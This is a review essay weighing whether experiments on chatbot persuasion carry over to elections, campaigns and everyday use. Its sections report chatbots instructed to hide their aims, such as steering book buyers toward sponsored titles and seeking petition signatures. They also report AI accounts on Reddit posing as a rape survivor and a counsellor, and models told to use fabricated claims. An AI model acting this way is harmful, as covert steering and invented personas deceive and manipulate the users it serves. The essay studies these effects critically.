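# Ecological validity of experiments on AI persuasion and human–AI interaction

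## What the experiments do and what ecological validity asks of them

Ecological validity is how closely a study's setting, task and materials match the real situation its conclusions are about. It is relevant to a series of experiments, published since 2024, in which people exchange a few written messages with a chatbot and then report different beliefs about conspiracy theories, policies or political candidates. The chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to write fluent replies from vast amounts of text.

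The typical participant belongs to an online panel and takes part for a few dollars. She chats with the AI for some minutes because the study requires it, then answers a question she already answered before the chat. Her confidence in a conspiracy theory might fall from 80 to 68 on a 100-point scale. The implications for a country of voters, most of whom will never have that conversation, depend a good deal on how the researchers designed the experiment. Two well-known studies used quite different designs.

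### Arguing with conspiracy believers

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections of conspiracy beliefs had done little because they were too generic. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and an LLM can answer the specific evidence each person cites. This idea challenged an influential view in psychology that people hold conspiracy theories to satisfy needs, such as a wish for control or certainty, and that counterevidence therefore does little.

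The researchers recruited American adults through CloudResearch Connect, a pool of paid survey takers, using quotas for age, gender, race and ethnicity. Each participant described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible and then the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, condensed the response into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers set aside anyone who didn't describe an actual conspiracy theory, rated the sentence below 50 or called the summary inaccurate.

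A randomly chosen 60 percent of participants then discussed their theory with the model, which had been given their reasons and rating and instructed to "very effectively persuade" them out of the belief. The other 40 percent, the control group, talked with the same model about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. Conversations lasted three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies often ran to hundreds of words. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI, but not that it had been instructed to change their minds. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a later study that removes features of the dialogue one at a time, points out that the participants' instructions described the AI as neutral. Afterwards everyone rated the same sentence again.

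Belief fell more in the treatment group than in the control group, by 16.8 scale points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second. The headline figure of "about 20 percent" is the size of the drop relative to initial ratings, not the share of believers who gave up their theory. In the first experiment, 27.4 percent of the treatment group ended below 50, the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group.

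Persistence, the share of an immediate effect that remains at a later follow-up, was close to complete. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, their ratings had not changed significantly from those given just after the conversation. About a third of each group had dropped out by two months, but in the treatment group, those who stayed had started with much the same beliefs as those who left.

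These are the original figures, and some have since changed slightly. In June 2026, *Science* warned readers of two problems, described in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*: the screening rules in the article did not match those in the analysis code, and a merging error had put stray rows into the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) revised the article's data archive, *Data from*, in September 2026, and it now lists 2,044 believers with complete ratings, down from 2,190 in the article. The reduction of about 20 percent and the two-month result still hold. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the findings in two experiments of their own at Dartmouth College.

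### Debating against the clock

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) compared how persuasive an LLM and a human opponent are, and tested whether personal information makes the LLM more persuasive. They paid 900 US residents from Prolific, another online panel, about $3.15 each for a task that took a median of 16 minutes.

Participants first filled in a survey on their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. A website then paired each of them with GPT-4 or another participant, and in half of the conditions the opponent could read those survey answers. The site randomly chose one of 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and the side each participant had to argue, regardless of their own view. Participants had one minute to rate their agreement with the proposition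 from 1 to 5, four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. They then rated the proposition again and learned whether their opponent was a person or GPT-4. About three in four of those who had faced GPT-4 had already guessed that it was an AI.

The researchers rescored the ratings so that a higher number meant a view closer to the opponent's. Compared with ordinary debates between two humans, GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of a higher final rating by 81.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval 26.0 to 160.7).

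The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an 81.2 percent increase multiplies them by 1.812. If half of the participants would finish above a given level on the rating scale after debating a human, the odds are 1, and multiplying them by 1.812 gives a probability of 64 percent. If only 5 percent would finish above it, the probability rises to about 8.7 percent. The result therefore does not mean that GPT-4 changed 81 percent of minds, or 81 percent more minds than humans did. Salvi and colleagues also report that personalised GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64.4 percent of the time, excluding cases where it and the human were equally persuasive. In a simpler analysis, its advantage was 0.36 of a point on the five-point scale.

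In every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to finish closer to the side they had argued for, so the model outperformed a baseline of human opponents who, on average, pushed people slightly away from their own side of the debate.

Without personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 percent, but the interval ran from a decrease of 16.2 percent to an increase of 77.3 percent, too wide to show whether it did better or worse than a human debater. The article originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The corrected P value is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The experiment still shows that personalised GPT-4 beat unassisted humans, but not how much of the advantage came from the personalisation.

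### Internal, external and ecological validity

A study has internal validity if the treatment, and nothing else, produced the difference between its groups. Random assignment is the main safeguard, and both studies used it. External validity is whether the result holds for other people, treatments, outcomes and settings. Ecological validity is the part of external validity that concerns how closely the study's situation matches the real one. A study can recruit a representative sample of voters and still have little ecological validity if what they do in the study is unlike anything they do elsewhere.

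The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined the term, used it more narrowly for the correlation between a cue a person can perceive and the fact it indicates. In an example from *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, an observer judges a stranger's age, and the ecological validity of each visible cue is its correlation with the stranger's true age. Today's usage is closer to another of Brunswik's ideas, representative design. According to *Keep it real*, this means that researchers should sample situations as carefully as they sample people.

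### Where the studies and ordinary life can differ

Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, describe four ways a study can differ from the real case: in its population, treatment, outcome or context.

**People.** Both samples consist of Americans who answer surveys for money. The debate sample was young, with 45 percent under 35 and fewer than 5 percent aged 65 or over. The conspiracy study excluded people who failed a short writing test, which is reasonable for an experiment based on typed conversation but removes some of the people least inclined to have one. However, Costello and colleagues repeated the experiment with respondents from Lucid, a supplier whose participants are less attentive and mostly do non-academic surveys. They still found an 11-point drop in belief, so unusually diligent panel members cannot be the whole explanation.

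**Treatment.** Neither conversation clearly corresponds to a real event. Someone who asks a chatbot about the moon landing usually hasn't first written out reasons for believing it was faked, and the chatbot usually hasn't been instructed to refute them. The debates are even further from daily life. People rarely defend a randomly assigned position under a time limit, and the researchers limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage, far less than a chatbot normally writes. Some of these differences could make the measured effect too small. Both studies also used models from 2023 and early 2024, which newer models have since surpassed.

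**Outcome.** Voters vote, donate, share things and argue with relatives. Both studies measured a rating, and the debate study measured it only once after the conversation. Costello and colleagues also asked about intentions, and treated participants were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promote their theory. The researchers tried to measure behaviour too, by inviting participants to sign a petition against the theory. They dropped this measure after raters checked 404 of the petitions, which GPT-4 Turbo had written, and a majority judged that only about half opposed the theory at all.

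Ratings are also open to demand effects, in which participants change their answers because they guess what the researchers hope to find. A participant who states a belief, reads three long rebuttals of it and then sees the same slider again can probably work out the purpose. Random assignment does not remove this problem, because the control group, which chats about cats and dogs, gets no such hint. The debate study has a milder version of the problem, since its main result compares two groups who both faced an opponent arguing against them. Participants who believed that their opponent was an AI moved further towards its side. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may simply find it easier to concede to a machine, but add that the causation could run the other way, with good arguments leading people to suspect an AI.

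**Setting.** In both studies the conversation was the task, with no news feed or friend competing for attention, and leaving early meant leaving a paid job unfinished. In this design, called forced exposure, participants are assigned to receive a message or conversation they might otherwise have ignored. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, explain why this matters with a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller. To be persuaded, a person must first receive a message (exposure) and then be moved by it (acceptance). Forced-exposure experiments supply the exposure and measure only the acceptance. They estimate an effect given exposure, which is the average change among people who have the conversation, compared with a control group.

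To estimate the effect on a population, one has to multiply the effect on participants by the share of people who would have the conversation at all. If a campaign's chatbot reached 2 percent of an electorate and moved each of those people by 12 points, the average across the electorate would shift by 0.24 points. This estimate holds only if the people reached respond as the paid participants did, and it leaves out the cost of getting them to talk to the chatbot.

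### What the authors claimed

Both teams drew practical conclusions from their experiments, though neither presented its experiment as measuring influence on a whole society. Costello and colleagues concluded that many conspiracy believers will revise their views when shown strong enough evidence. They proposed that search engines could answer conspiracy-related queries with AI summaries, and that AI-run accounts could reply to false posts on social media. They also warned that models without guardrails might talk people into false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) have since shown that this is possible in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

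Many of the limits they list are discussed above. The participants were mostly American and paid, and nobody knew whether the method would work on people active in conspiracy groups. They thought it quite unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot, and suggested attracting them with games, incentives and school lessons. They thus acknowledged that exposure was still an unsolved problem, which is somewhat at odds with the talk of deployment "at scale".

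Salvi and colleagues argued that worries about personalised AI persuasion are justified and that online platforms should take countermeasures. Yet they were more explicit than the other team about the gap between their experiment and real discussions. They listed the assigned sides, time limits, rigid format and paid panel as limitations, and wrote that "the ecological validity of our findings is limited". They presented the debates as a proof of concept and left open how persuasive LLMs are in natural discussions online.

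## The case that the results carry over to ordinary life

Someone who thinks these results matter outside the survey can concede most of the artificial features above and still point to later, more realistic experiments. Since 2024, researchers have repeated the basic experiment while making one feature or another more lifelike: they have used real candidates in the middle of a campaign, petitions that went to real organisations, and an online shop where the persuasion was incidental to choosing a book. A substantial effect has remained each time. The argument is that if the artificial setting had produced the early results, at least one of these changes should have made the effect vanish. The strength of this argument depends largely on which features the researchers changed and which they left alone.

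### Candidates in real elections

Changing voters' minds about a presidential candidate is a hard test for a chatbot, because by the autumn of an election year most voters have been hearing about both candidates for months. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which was instructed to be respectful and stick to facts. They rated their preference before and after the conversation on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). According to a press summary by Nature Asia (2025), they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so this was overt persuasion, in which the conversation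 is openly meant to argue for a position. Participants in the conspiracy study had not been told that the AI would try to persuade them.

Support for the promoted candidate rose by about 2 to 3 scale points, and the share intending to vote for that candidate rose by about 2 percentage points. After 41 days, roughly 34 percent of the shift remained, much less than in the conspiracy study. Shifts were larger elsewhere, reaching double figures when 501 Massachusetts residents discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. In experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, vote choice moved by roughly 10 percentage points among people who initially backed the other side. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that a few more facts made little difference. If so, the results from the American race understate what a chatbot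 could do in the many elections where voters know less about the candidates.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point and concluded that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale". Lin and colleagues were more guarded, describing the American effect as "not that much larger" than that of traditional advertisements. Their advertising figures came from earlier experiments with different participants.

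*Nature* published the referees' reports along with the authors' replies, and much of the exchange concerns ecological validity. One anonymous referee argued that a person who agrees to spend several minutes with a chatbot on a survey platform is probably more open to argument than a distracted or cynical voter. The authors conceded the point and added to the article that getting opposing voters to talk to such a chatbot would be "a major challenge", and that people who opt into AI studies may respond more strongly than others. They also reported that the effect was larger among participants who trusted AI but still significant among those who did not, so trust in AI can't explain all of it.

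The same referee asked for evidence of behaviour, such as turnout or donations. Lin and colleagues replied that they had debriefed participants before election day to avoid influencing the vote, so nobody knows whether the shifts would have affected actual voting. They nevertheless maintained that such models, "if deployed at large scale", could meaningfully influence election outcomes. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center's *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) reproduces, they write that their results "unambiguously demonstrate" that dialogues with language models can change voting intentions. The experiments support that statement, but the claim about election outcomes also depends on voters having these conversations.

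### Hundreds of issues and a comparison with advertisements

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 British political issues with 76,977 UK adults. This breadth makes it much less likely that the results depend on a choice of persuadable topics or an unusually good model, and it comes closer than any earlier study to following Brunswik's advice to sample situations as well as people. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, yet they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. This suggests that people who start such a conversation are often willing to continue it, though the study doesn't show how many would start one unpaid.

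Conversations with AI were more persuasive than single written messages. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 scale points, and a conversation with the same model was 41 percent more persuasive. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and a conversation was 52 percent more persuasive. One month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained. An earlier, smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), did not find interactive messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

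Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also suggest that the models persuade by supplying information, which, if correct, gives a reason to expect the effect elsewhere. They randomly varied the models' instructions and found that telling them to supply facts and evidence was the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point. People also change their views when they learn new facts from a news report or a friend, so this mechanism isn't specific to paid surveys. The researchers make this argument themselves, citing earlier work on how people persuade one another.

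When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that fact-checking rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had initially disagreed. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

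Later work complicates the account of the mechanism but strengthens the claim about the size of the effect. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The first measured support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Participants talked to a chatbot, watched a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement or watched an unrelated video. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the advertisement by 13.5.

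The advertisement on a second issue, the minimum wage, failed to load, so the researchers used an estimate from their own 2025 study, adjusted for differences between the samples. That estimate was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The second experiment, in November 2025, had no advertisement group. It had newer models argue against participants' existing views and found effects from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

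The immigration comparison has an advantage over comparisons that use advertising figures from other studies. The researchers imposed both the advertisement and the chatbot on the same kind of paid participant, so any persuasion added by the survey setting should have inflated both results. But the chatbot had more time than the advertisement and typically wrote over 600 words. An advertisement also needs much less cooperation from its audience.

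Chen, Kalla and Le copied the British study's instruction to use information, but it gave no overall benefit. It helped Claude and Grok but roughly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 to 11.0 points. Facts may still be the main reason conversations persuade, but the best way to use them seems to vary by model.

### Petitions and donations

Costello and colleagues had dropped their AI-written petitions as a measure of behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) instead used existing British petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The 14,779 participants talked either to an AI that tried to get them to sign and was told not to reveal this aim, or to one that discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. Signing was optional and meant going to a separate page, entering a real name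 and email address, and agreeing to receive messages from the organisation.

The persuasive conversations raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first experiment could also donate from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4, and those in the persuasion group gave 8 pence more on average.

These results count against the complaint that the research measures only movements of a slider, but they also give less reason to infer behaviour from those movements. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero in both experiments. With 15 versions to compare in one experiment and 8 in the other, the researchers could have missed a modest link. Still, the fact-based strategy was among the best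 at changing opinions and produced the fewest extra signatures. Most of the effect on behaviour came from people who already sympathised with the cause. A chatbot that gets sympathisers to act could matter in politics even if it changes nobody's mind, and researchers who record only opinions would miss that effect.

AI can also be compared with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models compete with professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours, and the best could win £1,000. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 scale points more than the debaters and 5.9 more than the canvassers. Participants didn't know whether they were writing to a person or a machine, so the difference can't be explained by people finding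 it easier to concede to an AI, a possibility raised by the earlier debate study.

The AI's advantage over debaters who had since been coached disappeared when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Ordinarily it wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. So the advantage applies to written chat and might not hold in spoken conversations on doorsteps, where the canvassers normally work.

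In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and the canvassers came from a firm that had raised funds for it. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. But participants were giving away small sums that they had just received from the researchers. The firm's real campaign had brought in £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, and the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot could persuade people to give that much.

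In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, typically after ten months, and the human effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. The researchers argue that a shift lasting for months is hard to explain as participants telling them what they wanted to hear. That argument is reasonable for the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't show how much of the other 11 points was real persuasion that faded.

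### Steering a shopper

In all the experiments so far, the persuasive conversation was the participant's task. People are more likely to encounter AI influence while using a chatbot for something else. In the political version of this, called stealth persuasion, a chatbot slips slanted arguments into ordinary conversations when a topic comes up, without telling the user. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a similar kind of persuasion in a commercial setting.

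In one experiment, 2,012 regular readers of e-books each chose a book from a catalogue of real Kindle titles, which they would receive after the study. One title in five, picked at random, counted as "sponsored". Participants who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top chose a sponsored book 22.4 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. The figure was 26.8 percent with a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, and 61.2 percent with a chatbot instructed to steer people towards them. Warning participants and labelling the sponsored titles lowered that last figure only to 55.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

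A chatbot told to hide its intent was less persuasive but still steered 40.7 percent of participants to a sponsored book. Few noticed, and participants' average accuracy in picking out the promoted titles was 9.5 percent, with anyone who saw no bias scored as zero.

This experiment is the closest to everyday use, because participants had their own goal and decided what to ask for. But many readers don't have a strong preference among unfamiliar novels, and most participants chose one dollar over the selected book. A voter's attachment to a party is presumably harder to change than a preference of this kind.

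### The Reddit experiment

The study that came closest to real conditions was run without its subjects' consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI-run accounts post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a commenter who shifts their view. In a draft summary, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones.

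Nobody on the forum knew about the experiment, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts used invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. In one condition, the researchers used a second model to guess the poster's age, sex and politics from earlier posts so that the reply could exploit them. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment ended. They decided not to publish after users and Reddit protested.

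The experiment is attractive as evidence here because people who don't know they are in a study cannot adjust their answers to please the researchers, and posters were free to ignore any comment. But its figures deserve little weight. Outsiders cannot check the analysis without a full paper and data. The comparison with humans was not randomised, because the ordinary commenters used as the benchmark chose which posts to answer. It is also unclear how much of the success was due to the arguments and how much to the made-up life stories. A delta is a public gesture by someone who came to the forum asking for counterarguments, and the researchers did not check later whether the change of view had lasted.

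### Do the experiments understate AI's power?

Some argue that AI could influence people more in ordinary life than the experiments show. Ethics rules restrict how researchers can deceive participants and require them to tell participants the truth afterwards. Someone running a covert campaign would not follow these rules. Most of the experiments also consist of a single conversation of about ten minutes, whereas a person may use the same assistant every day for years and come to rely on it.

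The evidence on deception supports this argument less than one might expect. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the bookshop experiment, concealment cut the steering rate by a third. Hiding the attempt may still be useful if it keeps users from complaining or switching to another chatbot, but neither experiment measured those effects.

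If effects fade over months, regular conversations might renew them or even build on them. They might also bore people, or teach them to discount what the chatbot says about politics. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list this among the questions for future research, and none of the studies described here settles it. In the election experiments, effects were larger among people who trusted AI more, so a familiar assistant might be more persuasive than an unfamiliar chatbot in a survey, though people who trust AI may differ from others in many ways.

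The experiments have changed how conversations begin less than anything else. In the election studies, the 707-issue study, the comparison with advertisements, the petitions and the contests with human experts, researchers assigned the conversations to paid volunteers. The book buyers steered their own conversations, but researchers had chosen the task and given them the chatbot. Only the Reddit users came across the AI in their everyday lives, though they had asked strangers to change their minds.

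## The case that the experiments overstate real influence

Nearly all of the experiments gave the AI something that campaigns spend a great deal of money trying to get: a person willing to listen. A sceptic can therefore accept every measured effect as real and still argue that, outside a study, it would apply to very few people. The argument rests on a simple relation:

population effect = share who have the conversation × effect given exposure × share of the effect that lasts

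When researchers assign the conversation, the first term is 100 percent by design. The experiments estimate the second term, and some also estimate the third. Because the terms multiply, one very small term keeps the product small even if the others are large.

The 2024 American election experiment moved voting intentions by about 2 percentage points. It also changed participants' ratings of the candidates, but 34 percent of that change remained after 41 days. If the shift in voting intentions fades at the same rate, a conversation with every voter in the country would produce a shift of about 0.7 points after 41 days.

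The relation is a simplification because it treats the people reached as if they were paid participants and leaves out anything they pass on to friends.

### Captive audiences and real campaigns

Experiments found more persuasion than surveys of real campaigns did long before chatbots existed. The psychologist Carl Hovland tried to explain the gap in 1959, in *Reconciling Conflicting Results Derived from Experimental and Survey Studies of Attitude Change*. Experiments often found that a third to a half of an audience changed its opinion after a message, whereas surveys of voters during campaigns found that perhaps 5 percent did. Hovland thought both could be right because they studied different situations. An experimenter has a captive audience, while the people who choose to hear a political message in ordinary life mostly agree with it already. Experimenters also tended to pick issues on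 which opinions change easily, and to measure opinions soon after the message. The AI experiments also use captive audiences and mostly measure opinions soon after the message, but they don't always pick issues on which opinions change easily.

Field experiments, in which a campaign contacts some randomly chosen voters during a real election and leaves others alone, offer a more direct check. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 49 of them and concluded that the best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. They found persuasion in only two rare circumstances. In the first, a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and a campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. In the second, a campaign contacted voters long before election day and researchers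 measured the effect immediately, but that effect faded.

The comparison with AI isn't exact, because many of the AI experiments concern policies, and people may be easier to persuade about policies than about candidates. But if professional campaigns can barely change votes in the field, an advantage of a few scale points over canvassers in a paid text chat is weak evidence that a chatbot would do much better.

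### What a conversation costs

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the monetary cost of exposing people to persuasion, starting with two survey experiments on Prolific. In the first, some participants chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about lower college fees for illegal immigrants, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the policy. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points five weeks later. In the second experiment, a newer Claude model did no better than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues.

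The researchers then looked for people willing to talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting users to have a conversation, and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. When they offered users $1 each, they spent $96.35 on advertisements and $168 on gift cards, and got 102 conversations, 73 of which contained at least two messages from the user. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer, fewer than 1% wrote more than one message.

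To estimate the cost of persuading one person, Chen and colleagues assumed that each conversation had the 5-point effect they had measured after five weeks. A conversation from the unpaid invitation cost $3.68, including the cost of running the model, so persuading one person cost about $74 ($3.68 / 0.05). The figure was $53 for the $1 offer and $48 for Prolific. They estimated $100 for a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, the version in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* has almost the same figures, $48 to $75 for the chatbot and $100 for the advertisement. In all of these estimates, a "persuaded voter" is one more person who supports the college-fee policy, and that person may not vote differently as a result.

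The comparison that makes the chatbot look like the better buy treats the two methods very differently. Chen and colleagues had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's survey effect would survive if the video ran as a real YouTube advertisement. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1 percent, for the advertisement but left the chatbot's effect at 100 percent. They are open about both choices and acknowledge that the second could overstate the chatbot's effect, because people on Prolific engaged with the chatbot more than people who came from Meta.

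The last column below is a recalculation, not a result from Chen and colleagues. Applying the experts' median of 14 percent to both methods reduces the lasting effect from 5 points to 0.7 points.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Cost per persuaded person, as published in the preprint | Cost if both methods keep 14 percent of their effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | about $7 |
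| Chatbot, unpaid Meta invitation | $3.68 | $74 | about $530 |
| Chatbot, Meta invitation with $1 offer | $2.64 | $53 | about $380 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | about $340 |

An equal discount may understate the chatbot's effect, because someone typing replies is at least paying attention, whereas a YouTube viewer can look away, and because the researchers asked the experts only about advertisements. But a conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as a view. To match an advertisement that costs $7 per persuaded person, a chatbot would need a lasting effect of roughly 33 to 52 percentage points, which is larger than the effect in any of the political experiments, even immediately after the conversation. Even the newer chatbots that beat an advertisement on the same college-fee policy fall far short of that.

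The number of people a campaign can recruit into conversations also limits its influence. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500 people at the full survey effect. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the $1 offer to 130 million adults on Meta would produce 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million viewers and persuade 21,000 of them, even at 1 percent of the survey effect. If both methods kept 14 percent of the survey effect, the YouTube ads would persuade about 294,000 people and the Meta offer about 8,000.

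### What people think of AI outreach

Using a chatbot may also lose a campaign some goodwill. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political or social issue that mattered to them. Each participant then read a description of a campaign that took the opposite side and wanted to talk. The researchers randomly varied whether the conversation would be with a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether its purpose was to inform or to persuade.

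Participants judged AI outreach more harshly in both countries. On seven-point scales, they rated it a little over half a point less acceptable, rated the organisation behind it about half a point lower, and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. They also judged openly persuasive outreach more harshly than informational outreach, especially as a threat to people's freedom to make up their own minds. They rated this threat 0.87 points higher for persuasive outreach in the United States and 0.79 points higher in the United Kingdom.

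The result on willingness to take part supports the sceptic less, because AI made no detectable difference to it in either country. Persuasive intent lowered willingness by 0.23 points in the United Kingdom, while the 0.18-point drop in the United States could have been due to chance. Average willingness was below the midpoint of the scale in both countries, which suggests that people disliked the idea of talking to the other side at all and did not much mind whether a person or a machine did the talking. British participants who usually avoid political conversations even responded relatively well to the AI.

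Low willingness to talk limits AI campaigning, but it limits human canvassing too. It is also only a preference that paid survey respondents stated about a hypothetical conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that a campaign could get people to talk and still lose trust, and would not notice if it counted only replies.

### The 2026 midterms as evidence

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts the experimental results but argues that being persuasive is the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and he thinks shifting an opinion they already hold is harder still. He expects these bottlenecks to limit good uses of AI persuasion as well as bad ones.

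Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, the AI can write long paragraphs, and people trust it by default. He also suspects that people willing to take part don't hold their beliefs very strongly, though this fits poorly with the conspiracy study, whose participants had set out their own reasons for believing. He argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, and he looks for them in the American midterm elections of November 2026.

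Campaign texting was the closest thing in that election to the experimental conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns gave language models approved material and had them text voters, mainly to learn what people cared about and sometimes to change their minds. Citing CBS, Tadepalli reports that only 1.7 percent of one campaign's targeted voters responded, and that 10 to 20 percent of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more.

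NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports higher figures from Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which sells the service. He said that 5 to 10 percent of people respond and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. His firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Santalucia has an interest in quoting high numbers, but even by his figures, only 0.5 to 2 percent of recipients exchange ten or more texts.

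These rates make it possible to estimate the effect on a whole population. If 1.7 percent of voters reply to a text, each reply leads to the 2-point effect from the American election experiment, and 34 percent of that effect lasts, the shift among everyone texted is about 0.012 percentage points, or one voter in roughly 9,000. This estimate is high because it counts every reply as a full conversation.

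Tadepalli's other evidence from the midterms concerns advertisements made with AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had identified at least 164 of them by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By mid-October, spending had reached $137 million (*GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows*, 2026). Tadepalli puts the final total at $187 million or more, about 90 percent of it Republican, and notes that the Republicans lost badly. He adds that polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He reasons that if AI advertising had produced a late swing, Republicans should have beaten their polls.

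This is weak evidence about chatbots. Viewers can't reply to an AI-made advertisement, so its failure would not show that conversations fail to persuade. Such advertisements were also a small part of the campaign. The Wesleyan group's late-October release, *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), put advertising for the whole election cycle at more than $7 billion, so Tadepalli's $187 million was less than 3 percent of the total. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the AI-made advertisements.

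The polling argument also has problems. Polls can miss because the wrong people answer them or because pollsters misjudge who will vote. The final polls would already reflect any opinions that AI had changed before then, so a gap between polls and results could reveal only very late persuasion. The likely effect of AI texting, a shift of 0.012 points, is also too small to detect this way, since a four-point polling error is more than 300 times as large. The election results would have looked the same whether AI conversations were as persuasive as the experiments found or had no effect.

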